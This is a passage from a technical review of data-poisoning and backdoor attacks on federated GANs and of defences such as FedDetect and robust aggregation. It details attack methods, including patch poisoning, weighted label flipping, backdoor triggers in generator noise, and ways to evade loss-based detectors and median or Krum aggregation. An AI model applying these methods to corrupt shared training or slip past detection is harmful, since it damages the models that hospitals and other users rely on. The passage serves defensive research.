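A second defence in the 2022 study gives some support to the account. Every client trained with WGAN-GP, a type of GAN whose discriminator gives unbounded scores and is penalised if they change too steeply or too gently between images. The generator can therefore still learn from the discriminator's feedback even when the discriminator separates real and generated images perfectly. With the attack still under way, the FID fell to 110.40. Most images looked reasonable again, but the patch was visible in some.

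That is much closer to the mixture that theory predicts, which suggests that the collapse came from unstable training rather than from the patch itself. But Jin and Li changed the optimiser and the normalisation layers along with the loss, so any of the three could have helped. They also give no result for WGAN-GP without an attack, so the FID of 110.40 does not show that the defence removed all the damage.

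### FedDetect

The main defence, FedDetect, treats an unusual generator loss as a warning sign. It starts after ten rounds, to give the malicious discriminator time to learn the patch. Each round then has four steps:

1. Every client uploads its generator and its current generator loss.
2. The server looks for outliers among the losses with an isolation forest, the method that Zhao and colleagues also used in their revised defence against free-riders.
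3. If there is at least one outlier, but fewer than half of the clients are outliers, the server flags each of them and reduces its weight.
4. The server rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1, and averages the generators.

An isolation forest repeatedly cuts the range of values at random points until each value is on its own. Values that need few cuts are likely to be outliers. Suppose the four clients' losses are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0. A random cut between 1.0 and 5.0 has a 95% chance of falling between 1.2 and 5.0, which separates the client with the highest loss from the rest in one cut.

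The penalty grows with each flag. The first multiplies a client's weight by a decay constant $d$, the second by $d^2$, the third by $d^3$, and so on. After $k$ flags, the original weight $w_0$ has become

$$w_k = w_0\, d^{\,1+2+\dots+k} = w_0\, d^{\,k(k+1)/2}.$$

Jin and Li set $d$ to 0.9 for the lesions and 0.8 for the X-rays. The table shows the effect on one of four clients if the server never flags the others.

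| Flags | Weight left, $d = 0.9$ | Share of the average, $d = 0.9$ | Weight left, $d = 0.8$ | Share of the average, $d = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 1 | 90% | 23% | 80% | 21% |
| 3 | 53% | 15% | 26% | 8% |
| 5 | 21% | 6% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

A single false alarm has little effect on an honest client, while a client that the server flags in every round from the eleventh onwards has almost no influence by the twentieth. But the penalty never expires, and 190 rounds remain after the warm-up. An honest client that the server wrongly flags in only one round out of 19 therefore has ten flags by the end of training, and almost no influence.

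In the 2022 experiment, this defence brought the FID to 131.72, close to the unattacked federation's 121.76. Combining the defence with WGAN-GP gave an FID of 102.53, and the patch disappeared from the images. In 2023, classifiers trained on images from the defended generator did about as well as those trained on images from an unattacked one.

The generator recovered even though the malicious client had kept its full weight for the first ten rounds. The damage from ten unprotected rounds seemed to last longer in Zhao and colleagues' tests on MD-GAN. However, each honest client here trained for thousands of steps after the first ten rounds, far more than the server did in the MD-GAN tests.

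### Fine-tuning, augmentation and a robust aggregation rule

Jin and Li compared FedDetect with defences other researchers had developed for classifiers. One was fine-tuning, in which they trained the generator for another 200 epochs on 500 clean images per class after federated training had finished. They also tried two kinds of data augmentation, with clients randomly flipping or rotating their images before training.

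The remaining defence was a robust aggregation rule from *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020). For each parameter, the server counts how many clients' updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If enough updates agree on the direction, the server applies the average change as usual. Otherwise, it applies the change in the opposite direction to undo whatever a minority of clients may be trying to teach the model.

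The table gives the LPIPS with a 32×32 patch, averaged over the two classes in each dataset.

| Defence | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Attack, no defence | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| FedDetect | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Random flips | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Random rotations | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Robust aggregation | 0.99 | 0.79 |

FedDetect was the only defence that worked on both datasets. Jin and Li found that fine-tuning's lesion images still did not resemble real lesions, even though its scores with one patch size were nearly as good as FedDetect's. Its score for malignant lesions was 0.57, better than the unattacked generator's 0.74. With the other two patch sizes, its average score on lesions was clearly worse than FedDetect's.

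Augmentation can protect a classifier by breaking the link between a mark in a certain place and a wrong label. The attack on the GAN doesn't depend on such a link. Flipping an image moves the patch from the right corner to the left, where the discriminator can still use it to classify the image as real.

Averaged over all patch sizes, robust aggregation had the worst result on both datasets, at 1.00 for lesions and 0.79 for X-rays. On X-rays it was worse than having no defence. One possible reason is that honest clients training a GAN often disagree about which direction to move a parameter. If noise alone decided each client's direction and the rule required all four to agree, they would agree on only one parameter in eight, and the server would move the other seven the wrong way.

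This was a single, unusually aggressive rule, so its failure is weak evidence about others. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results with a median, which takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. The system it tested converts MRI scans of the brain into synthetic CT scans and does not use a GAN. Four medical centres trained the system, and in one test the training images at one centre consisted entirely of noise. The table shows the average error at the other three, in Hounsfield units, the scale of density in CT scans.

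| Centre | Mean, no poisoning | Mean, one centre poisoned | Median, one centre poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87 | 504 | 89 |
| B | 119 | 842 | 118 |
| D | 69 | 683 | 99 |

The median removed nearly all the damage at two centres and most of it at the third. Raggio and colleagues note that Krum, another robust rule, needs more than four clients, so small federations have fewer defences to choose from.

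### Four similar clients that report their own losses

Like Zhao and colleagues' defence, FedDetect had an easy test, because Jin and Li divided the images among the clients at random. In a real federation, the honest clients' losses would probably differ more.

With so few clients, the isolation forest could easily flag an honest one. Its scores depend only on the relative gaps between the losses, so it treats losses of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.40 exactly like the 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0 in the earlier example. The last client again has a 95% chance of being alone after the first cut, although its loss is now only slightly higher than the others'. A client with an unusually low loss can be flagged in the same way.

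With four clients, FedDetect acts only if it finds exactly one outlier. This gives honest clients some protection, because FedDetect does nothing when two of them stand out. It also does nothing when two malicious clients stand out, although Jin and Li assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

The results from Raggio and colleagues suggest that poisoning may be hard to detect when clients differ. Their centres used different scanners and settings, and when one centre's images contained only 10% noise, the median was no longer consistently better than the mean. Raggio and colleagues suggest that such mild poisoning may look like the natural variation between centres. They did not test FedDetect, but a detector that looks for unusual losses could face the same problem.

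An attacker might also make its loss less conspicuous by marking only half of its images, although neither study includes this attack. Jin and Li's malicious client marked every image, so its discriminator could reject any image without a patch. With half the images unmarked, the discriminator would also have to learn what unmarked real images look like, and its loss might stay closer to normal. The generator might then learn to add the patch to about an eighth of its images, which would be less destructive but harder to notice.

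FedDetect also relies on clients to report their losses truthfully. The server cannot check a client's generator loss because it would need that client's discriminator, which stays private. A malicious client that could alter its report could keep its weight unchanged by sending a typical value.

Jin and Li assume trusted software, which rules out a client that sends an arbitrary generator with a normal-looking loss. Their experiments therefore give no evidence that FedDetect would stop such a client.

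### What "backdoor" means for a GAN

Jin and Li call their attack a backdoor because the patch comes from backdoor attacks on classifiers. In those attacks, the attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to some training images and mislabels them. The trained classifier then misclassifies images that contain the trigger but works normally on others. A GAN's generator takes random noise and sometimes a label as input, not an image, so nobody can use a patch to trigger a backdoor in it.

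The attack in Jin and Li's experiments damaged the generator indiscriminately. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies this kind of damage as availability poisoning, and uses the term backdoor poisoning for attacks that depend on a trigger. It notes that availability attacks can usually be detected with ordinary performance measures. Here, anyone who looked at the generated lesions or computed their FID would see that something was wrong. The attacker can prevent a federation from producing a useful generator, but would have trouble getting anyone to use the damaged one.

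A true backdoor, as defined in *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021), makes a generator produce the attacker's chosen output when it receives trigger noise and normal output when it receives any other noise. In one of the paper's examples, a generator of handwritten digits draws a devil's face when given the trigger. The attacker trains such a generator, or tampers with an existing one, and offers it to others as a finished product.

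In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) built a backdoored GAN by training its generator against two discriminators. One compared the generator's output from ordinary noise with the normal training data, and the other compared its output from trigger noise with the attacker's desired data. The trigger was a value of −100 in the last position of the noise vector. Ordinary sampling would never produce this value because it draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

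The digit generator drew only the digits 0 to 4 when given the trigger. Without the trigger, the FID on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces was within about 2% of a clean GAN's, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the attack.

Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Backdoor Training Paradigm in Generative Adversarial Networks*, found the same pattern in several such attacks. The attacker adds a second term to the normal training loss:

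$$L = L_o + \lambda L_b .$$

Here $L_o$ keeps the ordinary output normal, $L_b$ trains the response to the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attacker needs control of the training process, which Jin and Li's malicious client does not have. That client can change its images, but it cannot link a particular noise vector to a particular output. Changing labels comes closer to a hidden effect, because it can alter what a conditional generator generates for one class without affecting the others, as in the attack by Shah and Ghosh.

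A client that could alter its training software might be able to plant a real backdoor in a federated GAN by training its generator against a second discriminator, as Salem and colleagues did, and uploading the result. Averaging would weaken the backdoor, but honest clients would not train against it, because they would never sample the trigger noise. FedDetect might not detect it either, since the generator loss on ordinary noise could remain normal.

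## Flipped labels in federated conditional GANs

Jin and Li's patch visibly ruined nearly every image. An attacker who changes labels instead of images can make the generator draw good pictures of the wrong thing. Shah and Ghosh tested this in August 2026 on conditional GANs in federations of 50 clients. The malicious clients label their images of 3s as 2s but otherwise train as usual. In a second variant, each mislabelled image also counts five times in the client's training. The attacker wants a generator that often draws a 3 when the user asks for a 2, but works normally for every other label. In a medical federation, the same attack could make a generator produce images of malignant lesions under the label "benign".

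### How the label makes a narrow change possible

A conditional GAN has some parameters that affect only one label, so an attacker can change the output for that label without disturbing the others much. Shah and Ghosh used a design in which this separation is unusually clear. Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, started from the ideal discriminator's unbounded score for an image $x$ with label $y$. With $q$ for the real data and $p$ for the generated data, this score splits into two parts:

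$$\log\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)} = \log\frac{q(y|x)}{p(y|x)} + \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

The first part measures how well the label fits the image, and the second how real the image looks whatever its label. The projection discriminator has a component for each:

$$D(x,y) = h(x)^\top e(y) + b(x).$$

Here $h(x)$ is a list of features that the network extracts from the image, and $e(y)$ is a list of the same length that it learns for each label. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

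Suppose there are only two features, one for 2-like shapes and one for 3-like shapes, so that a clear 2 has $h = (1,0)$ and a clear 3 has $h = (0,1)$. If $e(2) = (2,-2)$, the label 2 adds 2 to the score of a clear 2 and subtracts 2 from the score of a clear 3. A client that trains on 3s labelled as 2s raises the second entry of $e(2)$. It doesn't change $e(7)$, which isn't used to score images labelled 2. Relabelling doesn't change the images either, so $q(x)$ and the ideal $b(x)$ stay the same unless the client gives some images extra weight.

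The generator has a similar structure. In each layer, every label has its own settings for scaling and shifting the features (conditional batch normalisation). The generator can already draw a 3, so moving the settings for label 2 towards those for label 3 can make it draw a 3 when given the label 2.

Earlier work on classifiers found similarly narrow effects. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 50 clients, five of which labelled their aeroplanes as birds. The share of aeroplanes the classifier recognised fell by 6.3 percentage points, while the changes for the eight classes not involved in the attack added up to only 0.3 points.

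### The mixture model

Shah and Ghosh describe the attack with a few quantities. A fraction $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious. Each of them relabels an image of the source class $s$ as the target class $t$ with probability $p$, and gives it weight $r$. The two classes make up shares $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ of the data. The attack then moves an amount

$$\Delta = \alpha\, p\, r\, \Pi_s$$

of source-class data into the pool of images with the target label. If $P_s$ and $P_t$ are the true distributions of the two classes, the generator's ideal output for the target label becomes

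$$\tilde P_t = (1-\beta)\,P_t + \beta\,P_s, \qquad \beta = \frac{\Delta}{\Pi_t+\Delta}.$$

So $\beta$ is the share of requests for a 2 that should return a 3.

For example, suppose 50 clients each hold 100 images of 2s and 100 of 3s, and five of them relabel all their 3s as 2s. The pool for label 2 then contains 5,000 real 2s and 500 mislabelled 3s, so $\beta = 500/5{,}500 \approx 0.09$. If each mislabelled image counts five times, $\beta = 2{,}500/7{,}500 \approx 0.33$.

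The two classes may not be equally common. If 2s were a tenth as common as 3s, the same five clients would reach $\beta = 0.5$ without any extra weight. A hospital that relabelled a common condition as a rare one could therefore have far more influence on the rare label than its share of the clients suggests.

Experiments on GANs trained on pooled data support the mixture model fairly well. Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, replaced some MNIST labels with random wrong ones and trained an ordinary conditional GAN. With 10%, 30% and 50% of the labels wrong, the generator drew the requested digit 87%, 68% and 48% of the time, close to the 90%, 70% and 50% that a mixture would give. On CIFAR-10, however, flipping 20% of the labels reduced the generator's accuracy from 75% to 51%, below the 60% or so that a mixture would give.

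Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada (2018), in *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested flips between particular classes, which resemble the attack more closely. They swapped cat and dog labels with 70% probability. When asked for cats, a GAN with a projection discriminator then generated images that a classifier labeled as cats 36% of the time and dogs 56% of the time. Reproducing the mixture of training images labeled "cat" would give 30% cats and 70% dogs.

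### Linear damage and quadratic deviation

Shah and Ghosh measure the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_P[\log (P/Q)]$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when $Q$ rarely produces what $P$ often does. Their source divergence, $\text{KL}(P_s\|\tilde P_t)$, falls as the output for label 2 comes to resemble real 3s. Their target divergence, $\text{KL}(P_t\|\tilde P_t)$, rises as that output departs from real 2s.

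Both results follow from writing the mixture as

$$\tilde P_t = P_t\,(1+\beta\eta), \qquad \eta(x) = \frac{P_s(x)}{P_t(x)} - 1 ,$$

and using $\log(1+v) \approx v - v^2/2$ for small $v$. For the source divergence,

$$\text{KL}(P_s\|\tilde P_t) = \text{KL}(P_s\|P_t) - \mathbb{E}_{P_s}[\log(1+\beta\eta)] \approx \text{KL}(P_s\|P_t) - \beta\,\chi^2 ,$$

where $\chi^2 = \int P_s^2/P_t\,dx - 1$ measures how distinct the two classes are. The fall is linear in $\beta$. For the target divergence,

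$$\text{KL}(P_t\|\tilde P_t) = -\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\log(1+\beta\eta)] \approx -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\eta] + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\eta^2] .$$

The linear term is zero because $\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\eta] = \int P_s\,dx - \int P_t\,dx = 1 - 1 = 0$. Since $\mathbb{E}_{P_t}[\eta^2] = \chi^2$, the target divergence is about $\beta^2\chi^2/2$.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that 80% of 2s and 20% of 3s have a flat base, and that this is the only feature anyone measures.

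| $\beta$ | Share of "2s" with a flat base | Source divergence | Target divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 0.64 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.49 | 0.036 |

Doubling $\beta$ nearly doubles the fall in the source divergence, from 0.19 to 0.34, but multiplies the target divergence by 3.6.

Shah and Ghosh conclude that the attack is effective and hard to detect because its damage grows linearly with $\beta$, while the KL divergence that would reveal it grows only quadratically. The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on that choice of detector. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so it starts out quadratic for any smooth change, harmful or not. The share of wrong images equals $\beta$, so it grows linearly. If 9% of the images for label 2 were 3s, someone who looked at 50 of them would have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one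 3.

The approximations also require the ratio $P_s/P_t$ to stay within fixed limits. When people can easily tell the classes apart, this ratio is enormous for a typical image of a 3, so the approximations hold only for a tiny $\beta$.

Shah and Ghosh extend the model to attackers who relabel several classes as the target. For a given $\beta$, spreading the flips over several source classes can lower the target divergence, because $\chi^2$ for an average of classes is at most the average of their separate values. They call this a stronger attack but do not test it. It would be less precise, since a failed request for a 2 could return any of several characters.

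### Results on three datasets

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a 62-class collection of handwritten digits and letters whose images are grouped by writer. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Shah and Ghosh gave the clients different proportions of each class. Malicious clients relabelled every 3 they held as a 2 on FEMNIST, every 3 as an 8 on MNIST and every cat as a dog on CIFAR-10. Shah and Ghosh raised the number of malicious clients from 0 to 50 in steps of five.

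They chose these pairs because the classes look alike. By their formula, more distinct classes have a larger $\chi^2$ and would show a larger effect. Similarly, Tolpegin and colleagues found that in most of their CIFAR-10 tests on classifiers, relabelling aeroplanes as birds did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats, a pair the classifier already confused.

The next table compares the overall FID with the FID for the target label alone when mislabelled images count five times. Shah and Ghosh give no FIDs for the unweighted attack.

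| Malicious clients | $\beta$ | FEMNIST, overall | FEMNIST, target | MNIST, overall | MNIST, target | CIFAR-10, overall | CIFAR-10, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28.4 | 31.7 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 28.6 | 47.2 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 52.9 | 84.1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 28.8 | 56.1 | 9.3 | 23.0 | 53.4 | 98.7 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 9.5 | 27.4 | 54.1 | 113.5 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 30.1 | 89.4 | 10.0 | 39.8 | 56.0 | 149.2 |

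Five malicious clients raised the target-label FID by 49% on FEMNIST, 81% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10, but the overall FID rose by only about 1% or less.

FID ignores labels, so the overall score mainly reflects how often each class appears, which changes only slightly. If the user requests every FEMNIST class equally often and $\beta$ is 0.33, 3s rise from 1.6% to 2.2% of the generated images, and 2s fall from 1.6% to 1.1%. With only ten classes, the shift is larger, with one class rising from 10% to 13% and the other falling from 10% to 7%.

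Kaneko and colleagues had found the same problem with overall FID in centralised training. With a projection discriminator on CIFAR-10, they raised the rate of label flips between similar classes from 10% to 90%. The overall FID stayed around 11, while the average per-class FID rose from 26.3 to 39.1.

Images for the other FEMNIST labels looked the same to Shah and Ghosh at every level of attack. However, the last row of the table is an odd test of whether the attack affects only one label. It has no honest clients, so no image carries the source label and the generator has no real examples of it to learn from. The highest $\beta$ is therefore little evidence of what a subset of clients can do. The row with five malicious clients is the most realistic, though even 10% is a large share for a federation of phones.

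### Where the tables depart from the theory

Shah and Ghosh's experiments match the theory in direction, since the source divergence falls and the target divergence rises as more clients attack. The details fit much less well, although Shah and Ghosh report close agreement. The table gives their FEMNIST results with mislabelled images counted once ($r=1$) or five times ($r=5$).

| Malicious clients | $\beta$, $r=1$ | $\beta$, $r=5$ | Source divergence, $r=1$ | Source divergence, $r=5$ | Target divergence, $r=1$ | Target divergence, $r=5$ |
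|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 221.0 | 221.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 222.9 | 201.3 | 39.9 | 33.4 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 223.4 | 190.0 | 23.0 | 38.4 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 160.4 | 182.8 | 26.4 | 41.4 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 155.7 | 161.6 | 39.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 141.7 | 108.7 | 82.1 | 79.8 |

The target divergence jumps from 0.38 to 39.87 with five malicious clients and then falls to 22.97 with ten, whereas a quadratic curve starts out flat. A plausible reason is that the 0.38 was measured between the clean generator and itself, while every later value was measured between the clean generator and one from a separate training run. Two honest runs might also differ by 20 or 30 on this scale. A second clean generator, trained from a different random start, would have shown how much of the jump came from the attack.

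The measured divergences are also far too large for an exact mixture. If a share $\beta$ of the output is real 3s, then $\tilde P_t$ is at least $\beta P_s$ everywhere, and the source divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.33$ that limit is 1.1, but the measured values are 156 and 201. The corresponding limit on the target divergence is $\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.09$ that is about 0.1, but the measured value is 39.87.

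The way Shah and Ghosh estimated the divergences may explain part of this. They described each image by the directions of its edges, and measured its distance to its nearest neighbours in its own set and in the other set. The estimate multiplies the average logarithm of the ratio of the other-set distance to the own-set distance by the number of features. With 300 features, neighbours twice as far away in the other set would contribute $300 \times \log 2 \approx 208$. Small differences in drawing style between two generators could therefore produce very large values.

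Such estimates are also unreliable when there are many features. According to *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026), the number of samples they need generally grows exponentially with the dimension. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) adds that nearest-neighbour estimates are biased for finite samples, typically more so in higher dimensions. The bias in that paper's test was downward, so bias alone may not explain values this high.

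The theory predicts that the two variants have the same effect at equal $\beta$. However, at $\beta = 0.33$, the source divergence is 201 with extra weight and 156 without, and at $\beta = 0.5$, the target divergence is 38 with extra weight and 82 without. The variants' results are closer when the number of malicious clients is the same. With 25 malicious clients, the source divergence is 162 with extra weight and 156 without, and the target divergence is 41 with and 40 without, even though $\beta$ is 0.71 with extra weight and 0.33 without.

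An exact mixture would also require the source divergence to fall more and more slowly as $\beta$ rises, because the divergence is a convex function of $\beta$. With fivefold weight, it instead fell by 38 between $\beta = 0$ and 0.67, and then by 74 over the shorter interval from 0.67 to 0.83.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results add less support than they seem to. As the malicious clients in the unweighted attack increase from 5 to 50, the target divergence falls three times and rises six times, at exactly the same client counts on both datasets as on FEMNIST. The MNIST values are always about half of the FEMNIST ones, and the CIFAR-10 values about 1.4 times as large. Random variation between independent training runs on different images should not match this closely. Shah and Ghosh mention that the pattern recurs at a proportionally different scale, which they attribute to the variety of the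 images, but they do not explain why the rises and falls coincide.

The target-label FID does not follow the predicted curve either. It grows nearly linearly up to $\beta = 0.67$ and faster after that, although Shah and Ghosh call the growth roughly quadratic. On FEMNIST it rose by 15.5 points at half that $\beta$ and by 33.1 points at $\beta = 0.67$. Quadratic growth would have given only a quarter of the full rise, about 8 points, at the halfway value. This helps defenders because even a weak attack changes the FID noticeably.

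### How much the extra weight adds

The formula for $\beta$ counts an image with a weight of 5 as five images. Two features of the training make this an overestimate.

First, each client divides its loss by the total weight of its images. If a malicious client has 100 images from each of ten classes, its 3s have a total weight of 500 and its other images 900, so it divides by 1,400 instead of 1,000. Each mislabelled 3 then counts about 3.6 times instead of five, and every other image counts 0.71 times. With five such clients among 50, $\beta$ is about 0.27 instead of 0.33. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The correction is smaller for FEMNIST, where the same calculation with 62 equally common classes gives 0.32, so it cannot explain the mismatch in the table above.

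The second is that the server averages the clients' parameters in proportion to their dataset sizes. Extra weight changes the direction of a malicious client's training but not the client's share of the average. If clients train for only one step per round, averaging is close to training on the pooled data, and the extra weight has most of its effect. If they train for many steps per round, each malicious client approaches the best generator for its own data. For label 2, that generator draws 3s half of the time without extra weight and five-sixths of the time with it. If the server then mixed the clients' outputs, 5% of the images would be 3s without extra weight and 8% with it.

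| Assumption, with 5 of 50 clients malicious and ten balanced classes | $\beta$, $r=1$ | $\beta$, $r=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ghosh's formula | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| One local step per round, with the normalised loss | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Long local training, with the clients' outputs mixed | 0.05 | 0.08 |

In the last row, five times the weight raises the share of wrong images by only two-thirds. This would help explain why the number of malicious clients predicts the FEMNIST results better than $\beta$ does.

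FedAvg averages parameters, not outputs, however, and as the earlier example with two honest clients showed, an averaged generator can produce images that belong to neither client's data. Averaging could also suppress the influence of a small malicious minority. In the two-feature example, suppose that honest clients return $e(2) = (2,-2)$ and malicious ones return $(-2,2)$. With a tenth of the clients malicious, the average is $(1.6,-1.6)$, which still clearly rejects 3s. The unweighted FEMNIST results would fit such a threshold, since the source divergence did not fall with five or ten malicious clients and first dropped with 15. Noise in the estimates could produce the same pattern, and counting the 3s among the generated "2s" with a classifier would have been a more direct test.

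### Detecting flipped labels

Shah and Ghosh tested no defence. Their server only averages what it receives, and they leave robust aggregation and other checks to later work. FedDetect, which looks for clients with an unusual generator loss, might well miss this attack, because a malicious client's discriminator gets no shortcut like Jin and Li's patch. The client uses ordinary images with wrong labels, so its training should look much like other clients' training.

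In the results, the FID for each label gives the clearest warning of an attack. With 62 classes, 62 checks are enough, because anything that replaces the 2s changes the FID for label 2. Shah and Ghosh object that a defender does not know which classes the attacker has chosen and would have to monitor all 3,782 ordered pairs, but the defender does not need to check for a particular source class.

The checks need a set of real, correctly labelled images for each class. Miyato and Koyama used roughly 1,300 per class on ImageNet. Kaneko and colleagues did not compute per-class FIDs on CIFAR-100 because they considered 500 clean images per class too few. A server in a medical federation may have no images, and a public set from different scanners would raise the FID even if no client had flipped labels. Running a trusted classifier on the generated images would take fewer new images per check,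 but somebody would first have to train it on clean labels.

Some defences for federated classifiers use honest clients' correctly labelled data without collecting it. In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), each client tests the global model on its own images and reports how many the model classifies correctly in each class. The server works out what accuracy to expect from a client with that mix of classes. A client that has flipped its labels tends to report lower accuracy than expected, because the model's correct predictions count as errors against the false labels. The server also compares the directions in which clients change the model's last layer.

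When eight of 20 clients flipped all their labels on CIFAR-10 and the clients differed moderately, this method reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for plain averaging. It excluded every attacker and no honest client. A version that used the raw accuracies, without adjusting for the mix of classes, excluded an average of 18 of the 20 honest clients when their data differed strongly and nobody was attacking. Even with the adjustment, detection was limited when clients differed strongly and attackers also falsified their reports.

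A GAN version might ask each client to compare the generated images for each label with its own images for that label. Nobody seems to have tried this. An extra difficulty would be that a client with few images of a class could not reliably measure the generator's output for that class.

The server can also inspect the updates themselves. Tolpegin and colleagues took only the parameters connected to the source class in the classifier's last layer and reduced each client's changes to two numbers. When plotted, the malicious and honest clients formed separate groups, even when only 2% of clients were malicious. The server needed no clean data. In a projection discriminator, the corresponding parameters would be the label lists $e(2)$ and $e(3)$. A server could compare how each client changes these, provided that clients send their discriminators and secure aggregation does not hide individual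 updates. This extension is a guess based on the network's structure, and Tolpegin and colleagues tested only clients with similar data.

Excluding attackers would probably help even late in training. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments on classifiers, malicious clients that stopped after round 75 of 200 left almost no lasting damage. But when at least one malicious client took part in the final round, the classifier's rate of recognising the source class was lower than when none did, by an average of 12 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 24 for FashionMNIST. Shah and Ghosh's experiments do not show how quickly a generator would recover, because their malicious clients took part in every round.

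Researchers have also found ways to train a good conditional GAN on data with some wrong labels, without identifying which ones are wrong. Thekumparampil and colleagues corrupt the labels of generated images at the same rate as those of real images before the discriminator sees them. The generator can then match the corrupted data only by producing images of the correct class. On MNIST with half of the labels wrong, this raised the share of correct generated digits from 48% to 99%, and a version that learned the error rates during training did about as well.

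The method assumes the errors are spread evenly over the pooled data. In a federation, 45 clients may have no wrong labels and five may have relabelled every image of a 3. An honest client that corrupted its generated labels at the average rate would train its generator to compensate for errors its own data does not contain. A malicious client could skip the corruption step.

Honest hospitals can also disagree about labels. If one labels borderline lesions benign and the others label them malignant, its reported accuracy and its changes to those two labels could resemble an attacker's.

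## Robust aggregation and recomputed updates in a distributed GAN

Shah and Ghosh's server averaged what the clients sent, so one client could shift the result by any amount. Researchers have developed many rules for combining client contributions that limit this influence, mostly for classifiers. Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) tested one of these rules on a GAN in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* and compared it with a defence in which randomly chosen workers repeat one another's calculations.

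### Four rules that limit extreme values

Each rule takes the clients' updates, which are long lists of numbers, and returns a single update.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean, as *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines it, drops the largest and smallest values for each parameter, a fraction $\beta$ at each end, and averages the rest.
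- Krum selects one client's update. With $n$ clients and up to $q$ attackers, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-q-2$ nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the smallest total.
- The geometric median is the point $v$ with the smallest total distance to all the updates, $\sum_i \lVert v - x_i\rVert$. For a single parameter, it is the ordinary median.

Suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, so their mean is 1.05. The table shows what a malicious fifth client can do. The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest values.

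| The fifth client sends | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.84 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| −100 | −19.16 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The median and the trimmed mean stay between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever the malicious fifth client sends. Krum also rejects 100 and −100. But if the client sends 0.95, which lies between two close neighbours, Krum selects that value and the server adopts the attacker's update in full.

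*FAT* (2020) describes an attack that uses this weakness against a classifier. When the attacker changed all the weights, its update was too different from the others and Krum rejected it. The attacker therefore changed only the layer with the fewest weights. The same attack failed against the trimmed mean, which combines values from several clients.

### Small deviations in the same direction

These rules limit the influence of extreme values, so attackers can evade them by sending moderate ones. In an attack called "a little is enough", the attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates, and all send $\mu - z\sigma$ for some small $z$. These updates are hard to detect because they fall within the natural variation among honest clients.

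Suppose a fifth of a large group of clients is malicious. The honest values for one parameter follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and every attacker sends −0.9. About one honest client in six sends something even lower, so −0.9 does not stand out. The median of all the values is −0.22, and a trimmed mean that drops a fifth at each end is −0.21. Both have the wrong sign and are further from 0.1 than the plain mean, which is −0.10.

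One such step does little damage, but the attackers can push in the same direction every round. This is hard to detect in GAN training because each client's gradients are noisy and the useful signal can be small by comparison. Clients can reduce this noise by sending a running average of their recent gradients (worker momentum), but averaging does not remove the lasting differences between clients that come from their data.

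### When honest clients differ

With heterogeneous data, a robust rule can do harm even when there are no attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which an odd number of clients alternately hold the values +1 and −1. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return either +1 or −1, ignoring nearly half of the clients.

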